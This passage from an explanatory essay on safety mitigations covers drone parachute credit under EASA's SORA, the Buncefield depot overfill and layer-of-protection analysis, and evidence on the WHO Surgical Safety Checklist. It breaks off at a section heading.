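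Ground observation depends most on people. The crew watch most of the ground below, notice bystanders and steer around them. The operator gets one point for this, the same as for a parachute that removes 90% of the risk, by documenting the procedure and declaring that it works. Nobody has to measure how often observers miss bystanders. EASA caps the credit at one point, but in the notation used for the hospital robot, giving one point still means assuming that *c* × *e* is about 0.9.

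### One flight with and without a parachute

Suppose a company inspects roofs in a suburb with a 10 kg drone that measures 1.5 metres across and can fly at 25 metres per second. The suburb has 1,500 people per square kilometre, and the air risk class is b, the second lowest. The drone belongs in the 3-metre column, so its ground risk class is 6.

If everyone were outdoors, a crash over 65 square metres would hit 65/1,000,000 × 1,500, or about 0.1 people on average, and EASA assumes that most impacts kill. To stay within one death per million hours, the crew could then lose control only once in 100,000 hours. Each point of mitigation cuts the expected deaths by a factor of ten:

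| Mitigations counted | Ground risk class | SAIL | Deaths per loss of control | Flight hours needed per loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | V | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| Sheltering | 5 | IV | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Sheltering and a medium-robustness parachute | 4 | III | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Sheltering and a high-robustness parachute | 3 | II | 0.0001 | 100 |

The figures for SAIL IV and V match the rates that EASA gives for those levels. However, the bands are so wide that at 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same flight would have the same score but more than three times the expected deaths.

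The parachute saves the company a lot of work. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the drone's design, while at SAIL III the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. The number of objectives that need high robustness falls from four to one. The remaining objective is that the operating procedures are "defined, validated and adhered to", so the written procedures still get the strictest check even though the hardware demands have relaxed.

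Expected deaths per flight hour are the same in every row of the table. The company has used the parachute's credit to fly a drone that may lose control ten times as often, so if the parachute does not work, the risk is ten times the target. EASA (2024) gives a similar warning in a proposed standard for high-robustness devices. It says that they are no alternative to a safe and reliable drone, and that the criteria are strict because the credit relaxes the requirements for everything else.

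### What the designer controls

A 10 kg drone that strikes at 25 metres per second carries 3,125 joules, by the formula used for the hospital robot, ½*mv*². A parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second reduces this to 125 joules, one twenty-fifth as much.

The designer chooses almost everything that determines the second figure. In a steady descent, the drag on the parachute equals the weight of the drone, which gives

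impact energy = *m*²*g*/(ρ*C*A),

where *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravity, ρ is the density of the air, *C* is the drag coefficient and *A* is the area of the canopy. With a drag coefficient of 0.8 (a plausible value for a simple round canopy), the 10 kg drone needs about 8 square metres of parachute to come down at 5 metres per second. If the designer halves the drone's mass and keeps the same canopy, the energy falls to a quarter, about 31 joules.

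The designer does not control the wind. A drone descending at 5 metres per second has 170 joules of kinetic energy when it drifts sideways at 3 metres per second, and 625 joules in a wind of 10 metres per second. A limit on the wind speed for flying is again a written procedure.

Harm depends on what part of the drone hits what part of the person as well as on energy, so the 25-fold drop in energy does not mean 25 times fewer deaths. According to EASA, an impact with a 30% chance of causing a serious injury has about a 10% chance of causing death. If most unsoftened impacts kill, softening them to that level prevents about 90% of the deaths and is worth one point. SORA counts only deaths, so a parachute gets the same credit whether the person it saves is left with a broken leg or a bruise. A separate figure of 290 joules applies to drones sliding along the ground after a crash, so bringing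 the energy below 290 joules is not enough by itself for a parachute to get the point.

A parachute can also put more people at risk because it drifts. EASA gives the example of a multirotor drone that flies at 10 metres per second and could reach a height of 113 metres. If it falls without a parachute, it needs a safety margin of 49 metres. With a parachute that takes 1.5 seconds to open, a descent at 5 metres per second and a wind of 3 metres per second, the same set of formulas gives a margin of 83 metres. If the extra 34 metres take in a much denser neighbourhood, the starting score may rise by a point and cancel the credit. EASA therefore tells operators to recalculate the margin.

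Other designs, such as a drone that breaks up easily on impact, reduce harm without anything having to open. A drone under 1 metre across, with a top speed of at most 25 metres per second, scores a point less than a 3-metre one at every population density except on controlled ground. Nobody is on board to protect, and the owner can accept losing the drone.

The drone case therefore supports the idea that designers reduce consequences when they control what happens at impact, whereas in the spent fuel pond the consequence is usually fixed. But the number of likelihood measures hardly changes. Three of the four ground mitigations make the drone less likely to hit someone, and the 17 safety objectives mainly keep it under control. For drones, though, a single consequence measure can be credited with removing up to 99% of the remaining risk.

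### Opening the parachute without a pilot

A drone that loses power 30 metres up hits the ground in about 2.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. If the pilot takes 1 second to react, which is EASA's planning figure for manual actions, and the parachute takes 1.5 seconds to open, it opens as the drone hits the ground. With an automatic trigger that acts in 0.1 seconds, the parachute would open after the drone had fallen about 13 metres.

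At medium robustness, a parachute may still depend on the pilot, as long as the operator trains the crew to use it. The designer must show that the parachute and its trigger will still be available after the probable failures that could cause a crash. The designer must also show that no single failure can both cause a loss of control and make the parachute less effective. An accidental opening must not endanger the flight. The evidence can come from tests, analysis, simulation, inspection, design reviews or experience in service. Designers can also follow EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2512* (2023), a standard for medium-robustness devices that covers parachutes.

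For high robustness, activation must be automatic if the device needs activating, though the designer may add a manual button. The mitigation must reduce risk by about 99%, and EASA must verify this in a design report. The national authority, or a body it designates, then checks the operator's procedures, the training syllabus and the crew's competence. Automation removes the pilot's decision, but a person still has to pack and maintain the parachute, so the maintenance instructions and their value of *c* remain.

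A 99% reduction in deaths depends on both the parachute opening and the person surviving the softened impact. If each happens 99% of the time, together they prevent only about 98% of the deaths. Each would have to happen about 99.5% of the time.

### What happened to the emergency response plan

An emergency response plan sets out who will call an ambulance, put out a fire or warn air traffic control after something goes wrong. The European text of version 2.0 in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes it as a plan to limit the escalating effects of a loss of control. The emergency procedures, not the plan, cover steering the drone and opening the parachute.

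Version 2.0 of JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment*, published in 2019, scored the plan as a ground mitigation called M3. A high-robustness plan lowered the ground risk class by one point, a medium-robustness plan left it unchanged, and a weak or missing plan raised it by one point. The operator of the suburban drone could therefore gain as much from a high-robustness plan as from a medium-robustness parachute.

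Version 2.5 removed M3 from the scoring table, so a plan no longer affects the score. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, had already stopped accepting a high-robustness plan as a reason to lower the ground risk, in a September 2024 note in its guidance *SORA risk assessment*. The plan remains in the European rules, however. EASA amended its separate guidance on emergency response plans to reflect the new version, according to its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

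EASA's note does not give a reason for dropping the score and leaves the summary of such changes to JARUS, but the new scoring rules may explain why it was dropped. JARUS based the table of ground risk classes in version 2.5 on a quantitative model, and EASA (2023) told a workshop that measures that keep people out of danger would have to cut the number of people at risk tenfold to earn one point. Sending an ambulance does not change how many people are under the drone, so to earn a point the plan would have to save nine out of ten people who would otherwise have died. Under SORA's assumptions, most of them die from the impact itself. A plan that saved one in five would be well worth having, but it would earn only about a tenth of a point on this scale.

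There is a good case for keeping some credit for emergency plans. Ground observation also depends on a written procedure and people who carry it out, yet it earns a full point on the operator's own declaration. A crew that has rehearsed its emergency plan in front of an inspector has arguably offered better evidence. SORA also counts harm after the impact elsewhere, since it requires a designer who claims credit for a softer impact to consider fires and flying debris. If a device can earn credit for preventing a fire, a crew that reliably puts one out should be able to as well.

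The case is stronger when the drone has a parachute. Few people survive a 3,125-joule impact to the head, so an ambulance will rarely help. A parachute softens the impact, leaving more people injured but alive. If prompt treatment then halved the remaining deaths, that treatment would be worth 0.3 of a point.

Removing the whole point still looks right, because the scale has no fractions and a tenfold credit for the plan was almost certainly too generous. This is a judgement about *e*, how much the plan could achieve if everyone followed it perfectly. It does not show that written procedures should never earn credit, and version 2.5 has no such rule. National authorities may accept additional mitigations and set their own scores, so an operator with strong evidence for an emergency plan could in principle still ask for credit.

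### Adoption and evidence from service

Operators in the EU could use version 2.5 as soon as EASA issued its decision in 2025. National authorities could keep accepting applications under version 2.0 for a limited time, and EASA recommended six months. The agency expected existing authorisations to stay valid for two years, although each country can set its own period. Some flights approved with credit for an emergency plan may therefore continue into 2027. When EASA issued the decision, it had not yet updated its ready-made assessments for common types of flight.

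There is little evidence on how well the mitigations work in service. EASA's note contains no flight results, only a plan to collect the number of authorisations, feedback from authorities and operators, and data on usage and incidents. Authorisation counts and feedback cannot show whether a parachute works, but incident data could if operators report every occasion when a parachute should have opened, including those when it did.

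Even with good reporting, evidence from ordinary flights would accumulate slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a parachute opens at least 90% of the time, a designer needs 29 successes in a row. To show that it opens at least 99% of the time, the designer needs 299. A drone that loses control once in 1,000 hours would have to fly about 29,000 hours to produce 29 openings and 299,000 hours to produce 299. Designers can collect this evidence much faster by dropping drones on purpose. No comparable test exists for a crew's habit of watching the ground, because observers who know they are being tested will probably watch more carefully than usual.

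## The Buncefield fuel depot: how far a procedure or a device can be relied on

Early on Sunday 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, and the vapour exploded. Nobody died, but the explosion injured more than 40 people and started a fire that burned for five days. The depot had filling procedures, alarms, an automatic cut-off and walls to hold spilled fuel, so a hazard table for it would have listed measures to reduce both likelihood and consequence.

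The COMAH Competent Authority published *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, in 2011, after the criminal cases had ended. COMAH stands for Control of Major Accident Hazards, and the Authority is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency acting together as regulators.

### How the tank overflowed

At 6.50 on Saturday evening, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 3.05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the screen showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The same gauge triggered three alarms, set at different levels, and none could sound because the reading stayed below all three levels. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, so they did not know anything was wrong.

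A separate high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the pipeline valves when the tank's floating lid reached it. It failed to operate, and at 5.37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. A cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the pump for the firefighting water, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. A spark from the pump probably ignited it.

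The switch failed because of its test lever. To test the switch, a technician raised the lever, which set off the alarm circuit without any petrol near the switch. The technician then had to return the lever to horizontal and secure it with a padlock. Without the padlock, the lever could drop below horizontal, which disabled the switch. The lower position existed because the same model could also detect low fuel levels, a function nobody needed on Tank 912.

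TAV Engineering, which made the switch, did not explain what the padlock was for to Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch. Motherwell's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Nobody at the depot knew what it was for either. A test could therefore show that the alarm circuit worked but leave the switch disabled.

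The walls around the tanks, called bunds, should have kept the spilled liquid on the site. Three of them had no waterstops, the strips that seal joints in concrete, and the fire destroyed the sealant in the joints. Staff had seen one of these bunds leaking before the accident, but nobody had repaired it. Bunds with metal waterstops or metal plates over the joints held up well. Fuel and firefighting foam escaped from the others and polluted the groundwater.

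With the explosion as the accident, the failed measures fall into these classes:

| Measure | Meant to reduce | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filling procedures | Likelihood | They lacked detail, and each supervisor used the alarms differently |
| Gauge and its three alarms | Likelihood | The gauge stuck and silenced the alarms |
| High-level switch | Likelihood | Nobody had locked the test lever in place |
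| Emergency stop button on the screen | Likelihood | Nobody had ever connected it |
| Bunds | Consequence | They leaked at the joints and around pipes |
| Drains and firewater lagoon | Consequence | They were too small for a major spill |
| Fire alarm and water pump | Consequence | The pump probably ignited the vapour |

A working stop button could also have reduced the consequences, because a supervisor who pressed it after 5.37 would have limited the size of the cloud. Sound bunds would have reduced the pollution but not the explosion, since a wall around a tank does not hold vapour. The time of day may have limited the injuries most, because the large industrial estate next to the depot was nearly empty at six on a Sunday morning.

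The depot's own filling instructions did not say when, if ever, a supervisor could fill a tank past its high alarm. The company's head office had supplied a Loss Control Manual, but the depot had not put it into practice. The COMAH Competent Authority believes that doing so might well have prevented the accident. In the terms used for the hospital robot, the manual's *e* may have been high, but its *c* was close to zero.

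The gauge had already stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called Motherwell, but nobody established why it kept sticking. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck, because the supervisors did not record the failures in the defect log. One supervisor asked for a second high-level switch, and the staff brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full.

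### Multiplying the layers

After the accident, a task group from industry and the regulators proposed that fuel depots use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how reliable their overfill protection needed to be. The analyst chooses one accident, lists the faults that could start it and estimates how often each will occur. The analyst then assigns each layer of protection a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. They multiply the frequency of each starting fault by these probabilities and add up the results. If the total is above the target, the ratio between them shows how reliable an extra layer would have to be.

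Suppose a gauge develops a dangerous fault 0.1 times a year, an operator fails to answer an alarm one time in ten, and an automatic cut-off fails one time in a hundred. These figures are invented, but they are typical of the method:

| Condition of the layers | Calculation | Overfills per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and cut-off both independent of the gauge | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
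| Alarm depends on the faulty gauge | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Alarm depends on the gauge, and the cut-off is dead | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

The hazard table for this depot would list the same measures in all three cases. An analyst who saw three alarms at Buncefield and gave each a failure probability of 0.1 would have claimed a probability of 0.001 that all three would fail. When the gauge was the starting fault, the alarms deserved no credit.

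An analysis can be as wrong about the frequency of the starting fault as about the layers. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a study for HSE, found that companies often assumed 0.1 gauge failures a year without any evidence. The 14 failures at Buncefield between 31 August and 11 December amount to about 50 a year. If every one of those had threatened an overfill, even two working, independent layers would have let one through every 20 years instead of every 10,000. Many probably posed no threat, because the gauge may have stuck when the tank was far from full, but 0.1 a year would still be too low if more than one failure in 500 did.

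Protective layers can also depend on each other even when they share no wiring. Motherwell maintained the gauge and installed the switch, so its weaknesses affected both. Having each device also gave people an excuse to worry less about the other. The COMAH Competent Authority notes that the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, and the disabled switch made it more dependent on the gauge. It adds that the managers never looked at the two problems together.

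UKOPA (2008), a paper from the UK's association of onshore pipeline operators, records the main technical recommendation, that depots like Buncefield should have an automatic system to prevent overfilling that is physically and electrically separate from the gauge. In October 2009 a similar overfill led to an explosion at a fuel terminal in Puerto Rico. The investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015), lists the lack of redundant or independent safeguards against overfilling among the gaps in regulation.

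### Where the operator's 0.1 comes from

The operator's 0.1 is a human error probability. Very few sites have enough emergencies to measure how often people respond wrongly, so analysts usually build the figure from smaller parts.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States began doing this for weapons systems in the 1950s, according to *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (Kelly and Boring, 2009). Their best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), appeared in its final form in 1983 in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress or a confusing display. The analyst then considers whether someone would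 catch the error in time and whether one error makes another more likely.

Adjusting for dependence can change the answer a great deal. Suppose one person connects a delivery to the wrong tank once in 1,000 times, and a colleague who checks the connection misses one error in 100. If the two are independent, an error gets through once in 100,000 deliveries. But the colleague may trust the first person or have read the same wrong instruction. THERP has five levels of dependence, and at the second highest the chance of a second failure rises from *p* to (1 + *p*)/2. The colleague then misses about half of the errors, and one gets through in about 2,000 deliveries.

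SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC uses, starts with an error probability of 0.01 for working out what is happening and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by factors for the working conditions. In Kelly and Boring's example, a crew restoring a plant's cooling water has barely enough time (× 10), is under high stress (× 2) and faces a very complex task (× 5), so the error probability for the action is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1.

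SPAR-H's basic error probabilities for a supervisor who hears an alarm at a fuel depot add up to 0.011 in good conditions, and the total rises to 0.11 if there is barely enough time. An estimate of 0.1 is therefore fairly cautious for a well-prepared person with time to think, and about right for someone in a hurry. It is too low for someone looking at a misleading screen, because SPAR-H then multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 50, to 0.5.

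These factors also show what a depot needs before it can claim 0.1. The alarm has to be independent of the initial fault. The operator needs enough time to understand the alarm and stop the flow, since SPAR-H sets the chance of failure at 1 when the time is inadequate. The depot also has to train the operator, write down the response and have people practise it. At Buncefield, the petrol spilled two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. That was ample time to respond, but the supervisors had no signal that they needed to act.

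They also had no direct way to stop that pipeline. A supervisor who noticed the problem would have had to telephone another terminal or have someone activate a call point on the neighbouring site. A claim for "the operator" therefore has to cover the alarm, the telephone, the people at the other end and the valve as well. Some of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed accounted for part of this by giving the alarm and the operator a failure probability of 0.1 each, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

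Checking whether such estimates match what people really do is harder. Kelly and Boring counted more than 50 methods and described a shift at the NRC from inventing new ones to validating those it had. A later NRC method, IDHEAS, takes its error probabilities from a panel of experts. It aimed partly to reduce differences between analysts' results, which suggests that they had been getting noticeably different answers for the same task.

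Records from one of the fuel depots allow a small check on the error rates that depots assume. The depot made 960 transfers between tanks a year, and its staff selected the wrong valve 0.76 times a year, or about once in 1,260 transfers. Other depots had assumed once in 1,000 for a similar error, a figure taken from a published table. A third depot had used a more detailed method called HEART and arrived at about once in 270. The published figure is close to the recorded rate, but the records cover two years and so include only one or two errors. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The comparison is also a poor guide to how reliably staff respond to alarms, because choosing a valve is routine work, unlike answering a rare alarm at three in the morning.

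Collecting more data would be slow, as with the drone parachutes. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000, at the same 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 attempts without an error. One depot in the review received 14 ethanol deliveries a year, so it would need over 200 years to reach that number.

### What fuel companies claimed for their operators

Chambers and colleagues looked at 15 LOPA studies from British fuel depots and examined seven in detail, with the companies' names removed. Their main complaint was that in all 15, companies took figures from tables in BS EN 61511, the standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, without showing that they suited the site. This mattered most for human error, which was the main factor in many of the estimates of how often trouble would start. Companies usually put the probability of an operator failing to respond to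 an alarm at 0.1, with no evidence to support it.

Some companies also calculated very low probabilities of human error by dividing it into steps. One study considered a ship arriving with too much ethanol for the tank. It multiplied the 14 deliveries a year by 0.001 for the excess fuel, 0.001 for an outside inspector missing it and 0.1 for an operator missing it during the transfer, which gives one problem in about 700,000 years. This assumes that the three failures are independent, although the same wrong document could easily mislead both the inspector and the operator. NRC guidance on SPAR-H includes a final step that sets a minimum value, partly to catch results like this one.

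The starting faults in that study add up to 0.000235 a year, or less than one every 4,000 years. Another depot's study, for petrol, gives 11.8 a year, or about one a month. The petrol depot made roughly 14 times as many transfers, 192 a year, but its estimated rate per transfer was still several thousand times higher. Chambers and colleagues thought the first figure was too low and the second possibly too cautious. The petrol depot's company expected staff to miscalculate the free space in a tank nine times a year, which accounts for most of the 11.8. The depot could check a figure like that against its own records within a few months.

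Several studies counted the same person as two layers of protection. In one, a single operator answered both the ordinary alarm and the independent one, and the reviewers concluded that the company should drop one of the two layers. If each layer fails one time in ten, the two together appear to stop 99% of faults, but an operator who is asleep, busy or away from the desk will miss both alarms. In other studies, the two layers shared an electronic controller.

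The company running the petrol depot also claimed credit for noticing a spill. An operator walked around the site every two hours, so the chance of missing a spill in its first 30 minutes was 90/120, or 0.75. The company reduced this to 0.019 by counting two vapour and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed. Chambers and colleagues said it could claim no better than 0.75 until the detectors were in use. At Buncefield, the explosion came 24 minutes after the petrol began to spill, and a patrol every two hours would have had a one in five chance of passing in that time.

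Another company multiplied its estimated risk by 0.2 because it trained its staff and by 0.5 because it had a fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the estimate for the depot tenfold. The reviewers said that neither factor belonged in a LOPA. Their objection to the training factor is probably that it counts the same benefit twice, since an operator is assigned a failure probability of 0.1, rather than a much higher one, partly because of training.

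In 11 of the 15 studies, both layers of protection depended on someone responding to an alarm. The other four had an automatic trip. The studies' recommendations were better than their calculations. Eleven proposed an automatic or otherwise more rigorously designed system, which Chambers and colleagues considered a good position given the problems they had found. According to the calculation in one study, the new layer could fail up to 7.6% of the time, but the consultant recommended one that failed only 0.5% of the time, which was sensible because the figures were hard to defend.

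### Devices depend on people too

One objection to preferring devices is that Buncefield had an automatic cut-off and people disabled it. The gauge, the stop button and the bunds were also hardware, and people had built each one badly, failed to connect it or left it unrepaired. These failings were not unusual. In 37 events at nuclear plants that Kelly and Boring describe, analysts counted 17 cases of inadequate maintenance practices, 15 of failure to correct known deficiencies and 9 of inadequate testing after maintenance.

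The arithmetic for devices supports the objection. A cut-off may sit idle for years, and if it breaks, nobody knows until they test it or need it. If it fails λ times a year and a technician tests it every *T* years, the chance that it breaks between two tests is about λ*T*. If it breaks, it does so on average halfway through the interval and stays broken for the rest. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore about ½λ*T*. For a switch that fails 0.02 times a year, that probability is about 0.01 with annual tests and 0.05 with tests every five years.

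The device is the same in both cases, and only the written test schedule and people's compliance with it differ. In the invented example, testing every five years instead of every year would raise overfills from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year. Chambers and colleagues found a company that reported testing a level sensor once a year but assumed monthly tests in its calculation, which made the sensor look twelve times more reliable.

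The formula also assumes that the technician leaves the switch in working order. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a test leaves it disabled until the next one. That adds about 0.01 to the failure probability, however often the tests take place:

| Test interval | Breakdowns only | With a 1% chance of leaving the switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.011 |
| One year | 0.01 | 0.02 |
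| Five years | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Testing every month instead of every year reduces the risk from breakdowns by a factor of twelve but reduces the total risk by less than half. A company that wants a cut-off with a failure probability of 0.005 must be sure that its technicians restore the switch correctly more than 99.5% of the time. At Buncefield nobody knew what the padlock was for, so the chance of leaving the switch vulnerable was close to 100%, and testing every week would not have helped.

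A device does not automatically deserve more credit than a person either. One depot's float switch had an expected failure rate of 0.17 a year, which gives a failure probability of 0.085 with annual tests. That probability was too low, because the calculation left out the cables and the alarm. Under BS EN 61511, a company cannot claim a failure probability below 0.1 for a protection layer that does not meet the standard, whatever its own calculation shows. The usual figure for an operator is also 0.1. A company can claim 0.01 for a device because it can show how engineers designed the device, how often it fails and who tests it.

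Unlike devices, people can respond to things nobody planned for. The supervisors at Buncefield noticed that the gauge was unreliable and improvised with an alarm clock. Drivers and passers-by were the first to raise the alarm about the vapour. A broken switch gives no warning, and one misunderstanding about how to service it can disable every switch of the same type.

The remaining difference is mostly timing. An operator has to notice the alarm and respond correctly while the tank is filling, and nobody can inspect that response beforehand. The human errors that disable a cut-off happen earlier and leave a physical trace. The switch on Tank 912 had been in place for more than 17 months before the accident, and on any day when the lever was down or unsecured, anyone who knew what to look for could have seen it. This advantage depends on someone checking. The depot's auditors checked whether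 safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or whether they worked.

Engineers can also make a device depend less on people, which is much harder to do with a safeguard that relies on an operator's attention. TAV could have warned every customer about the padlock, which would have helped where the right technician read and remembered the warning. After the accident, the company instead added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal, so even a technician who has never heard of the padlock can no longer disable the switch that way.

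## The surgical safety checklist: one procedure, different results

The World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist sets out points that the surgical team confirms aloud during an operation. No physical device, such as a pin or padlock, can make the team hold this conversation. WHO launched the checklist in Washington on 25 June 2008, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal. Hospitals use the checklist far more often than a fuel depot receives a delivery, so researchers can measure its effects.

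### What the team says at each pause

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, designed and tested the 19-item list. The team stops three times:

| Pause | Checks that prevent an error | Checks that prepare for a complication |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | Identity, consent, procedure and marked site; known allergies | Oxygen monitor working; equipment and help ready for a difficult airway; drips and fluids ready if the patient may lose 500 ml of blood |
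| Time out, before the first cut | Identity, site and procedure again; antibiotics given within the past hour; sterile instruments; correct scans on display | Surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each describe what could go wrong, including expected blood loss |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Needles, sponges and instruments counted; specimens labelled; equipment faults noted | Main concerns for the patient's recovery |

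At the time out, everyone also gives their name and role. This step could belong in both columns, since knowing a colleague's name may make it easier to speak up about an error or to ask for help in an emergency.

The drips let the team replace blood quickly, which reduces the consequence if the bleeding counts as the accident, but they do not make bleeding less likely. The oxygen monitor is an engineered safeguard, and the written item is meant to ensure that someone has attached it and switched it on.

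Haynes and colleagues tracked six of the checks, and compliance rose most for those that prevent errors. Staff confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud for 92% of patients, up from 54%, and gave antibiotics at the right time for 83%, up from 56%. Among patients expected to lose a lot of blood, the share with enough drips in place before the operation rose only from 58% to 63%, which could be chance. That share fell at six of the eight hospitals, and the average rose mainly because one hospital went from 32% to 100%. If the checklist helped these patients, better preparation for bleeding was probably not the main reason.

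### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

The eight hospitals ranged from a university centre in Seattle to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Haynes and colleagues followed 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after it, all aged 16 or over and having non-cardiac surgery. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

Those percentages correspond to only about 56 deaths before and 32 after. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be anywhere from 17% to 65%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

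The study also had no control group. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, so anything else that changed between the two periods could look like an effect of the checklist. They kept the study under a year to limit this problem, and the mix of patients hardly changed. WHO then estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and the UK began a national programme within weeks.

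Ontario provided a much larger test because its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that introduced one between June 2008 and September 2010. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period before the introduction with one after it, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The first period included 109,341 operations and the second 106,370.

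The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%. If the checklist caused this, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months. But a difference that large would arise by chance 7% or 13% of the time, depending on the statistical model, and both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

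About 61% of the Ontario patients had day surgery, and a fifth had eye operations, so many of them had little risk to remove. However, death rates fell by a similar proportion among patients who stayed in hospital (1.71% to 1.58%) and those who had emergency surgery (4.51% to 4.12%). Neither change was statistically significant.

### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial of the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals, which they believed was the first trial of its kind. Five surgical specialties all started without the checklist, and a new one began using it every three to four weeks, in random order. Some specialties were using it while others were still waiting, which helps to separate its effect from a general improvement in care.

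The complication rate fell from 19.9% before the checklist was introduced to 12.4% in the 3,083 operations afterward, a large drop estimated at between 5.5 and 9.5 percentage points. People usually quote a rate of 11.5%, which covers only the 2,263 operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. The 12.4% rate is the fairer comparison because it does not depend on which patients got a complete checklist.

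Haugen and colleagues do not calculate the complication rate for the 820 patients without complete checklists. If 12.4% of all the patients and 11.5% of those with complete checklists had complications, the rate among the other 820 was about 15%. That is well below 19.9%, although their teams had skipped some or all of the checklist. A partly completed checklist may help, or staff may have become more careful in general. Part of the drop may also have come from a change in the kinds of operation.

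The mix of operations changed. Orthopaedics made up 33% of operations before the checklist but 55% of those with a complete one, and orthopaedic patients have far fewer complications than heart patients. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for this, and the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. But their adjusted analysis leaves out the 820 operations. It also treats each operation as independent, although patients in one specialty share surgeons and routines. With only five specialties, the range should probably be wider than the stated 1.59 to 2.40 times the odds.

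Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The patient numbers show that this comparison also excludes people with incomplete checklists.

### Recorded compliance and actual compliance

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98% after that. A coordinator at each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, usually decides whether the team has completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* discusses an editorial that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote on the Ontario study.

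Figures from elsewhere are mostly lower than Ontario's 98%. At a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in 39% of operations, according to Urbach and colleagues. In the Nepalese audit, staff did not fill it in for 38% of emergency operations. They held the time out in 67% of emergencies, confirmed the patient's identity in 53% and marked the site in 20%. We can't infer Ontario's true rate from these figures, but they make 98% hard to accept as a measure of how often teams there did every check.

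Part of the gap comes from differences in what counts as using the checklist. In the Norwegian trial, teams used at least some of it in 93% of operations and all three parts in 73%, so a hospital could honestly report either number as its rate of use.

The larger problem is that a tick may not match what the team did. A tick beside "antibiotics" can mean that the anaesthetist gave the drug twenty minutes earlier and confirmed it aloud, or that a nurse assumed so and filled in the form later. The patient is protected only if the drug was given, so a hospital that only counts completed forms can make the same mistake as Buncefield's auditors.

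In the eight-hospital study, teams completed all six tracked checks in 34% of cases before the checklist was introduced and in only 57% afterward. These figures leave out the introductions and briefings, because Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often teams did them.

A single compliance figure can also hide improvement in the item that matters. At one of the eight hospitals, no patient received all six checks before or after the checklist was introduced, largely because staff almost never did a formal airway assessment. But correctly timed antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The antibiotics had probably prevented many infections.

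Another hospital had the opposite result. Its staff did all six checks for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The briefings may have helped, or people may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the overall result, but teams without one still knew their hospital was in a study.

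The best way to measure actual compliance is for someone outside the team to watch. Dutch researchers van Schoten, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues used structured observation to measure how often surgical teams did the time out. However, surgical teams, like drone crews under test, may take more care when someone is watching.

### Completed checklists and healthier patients

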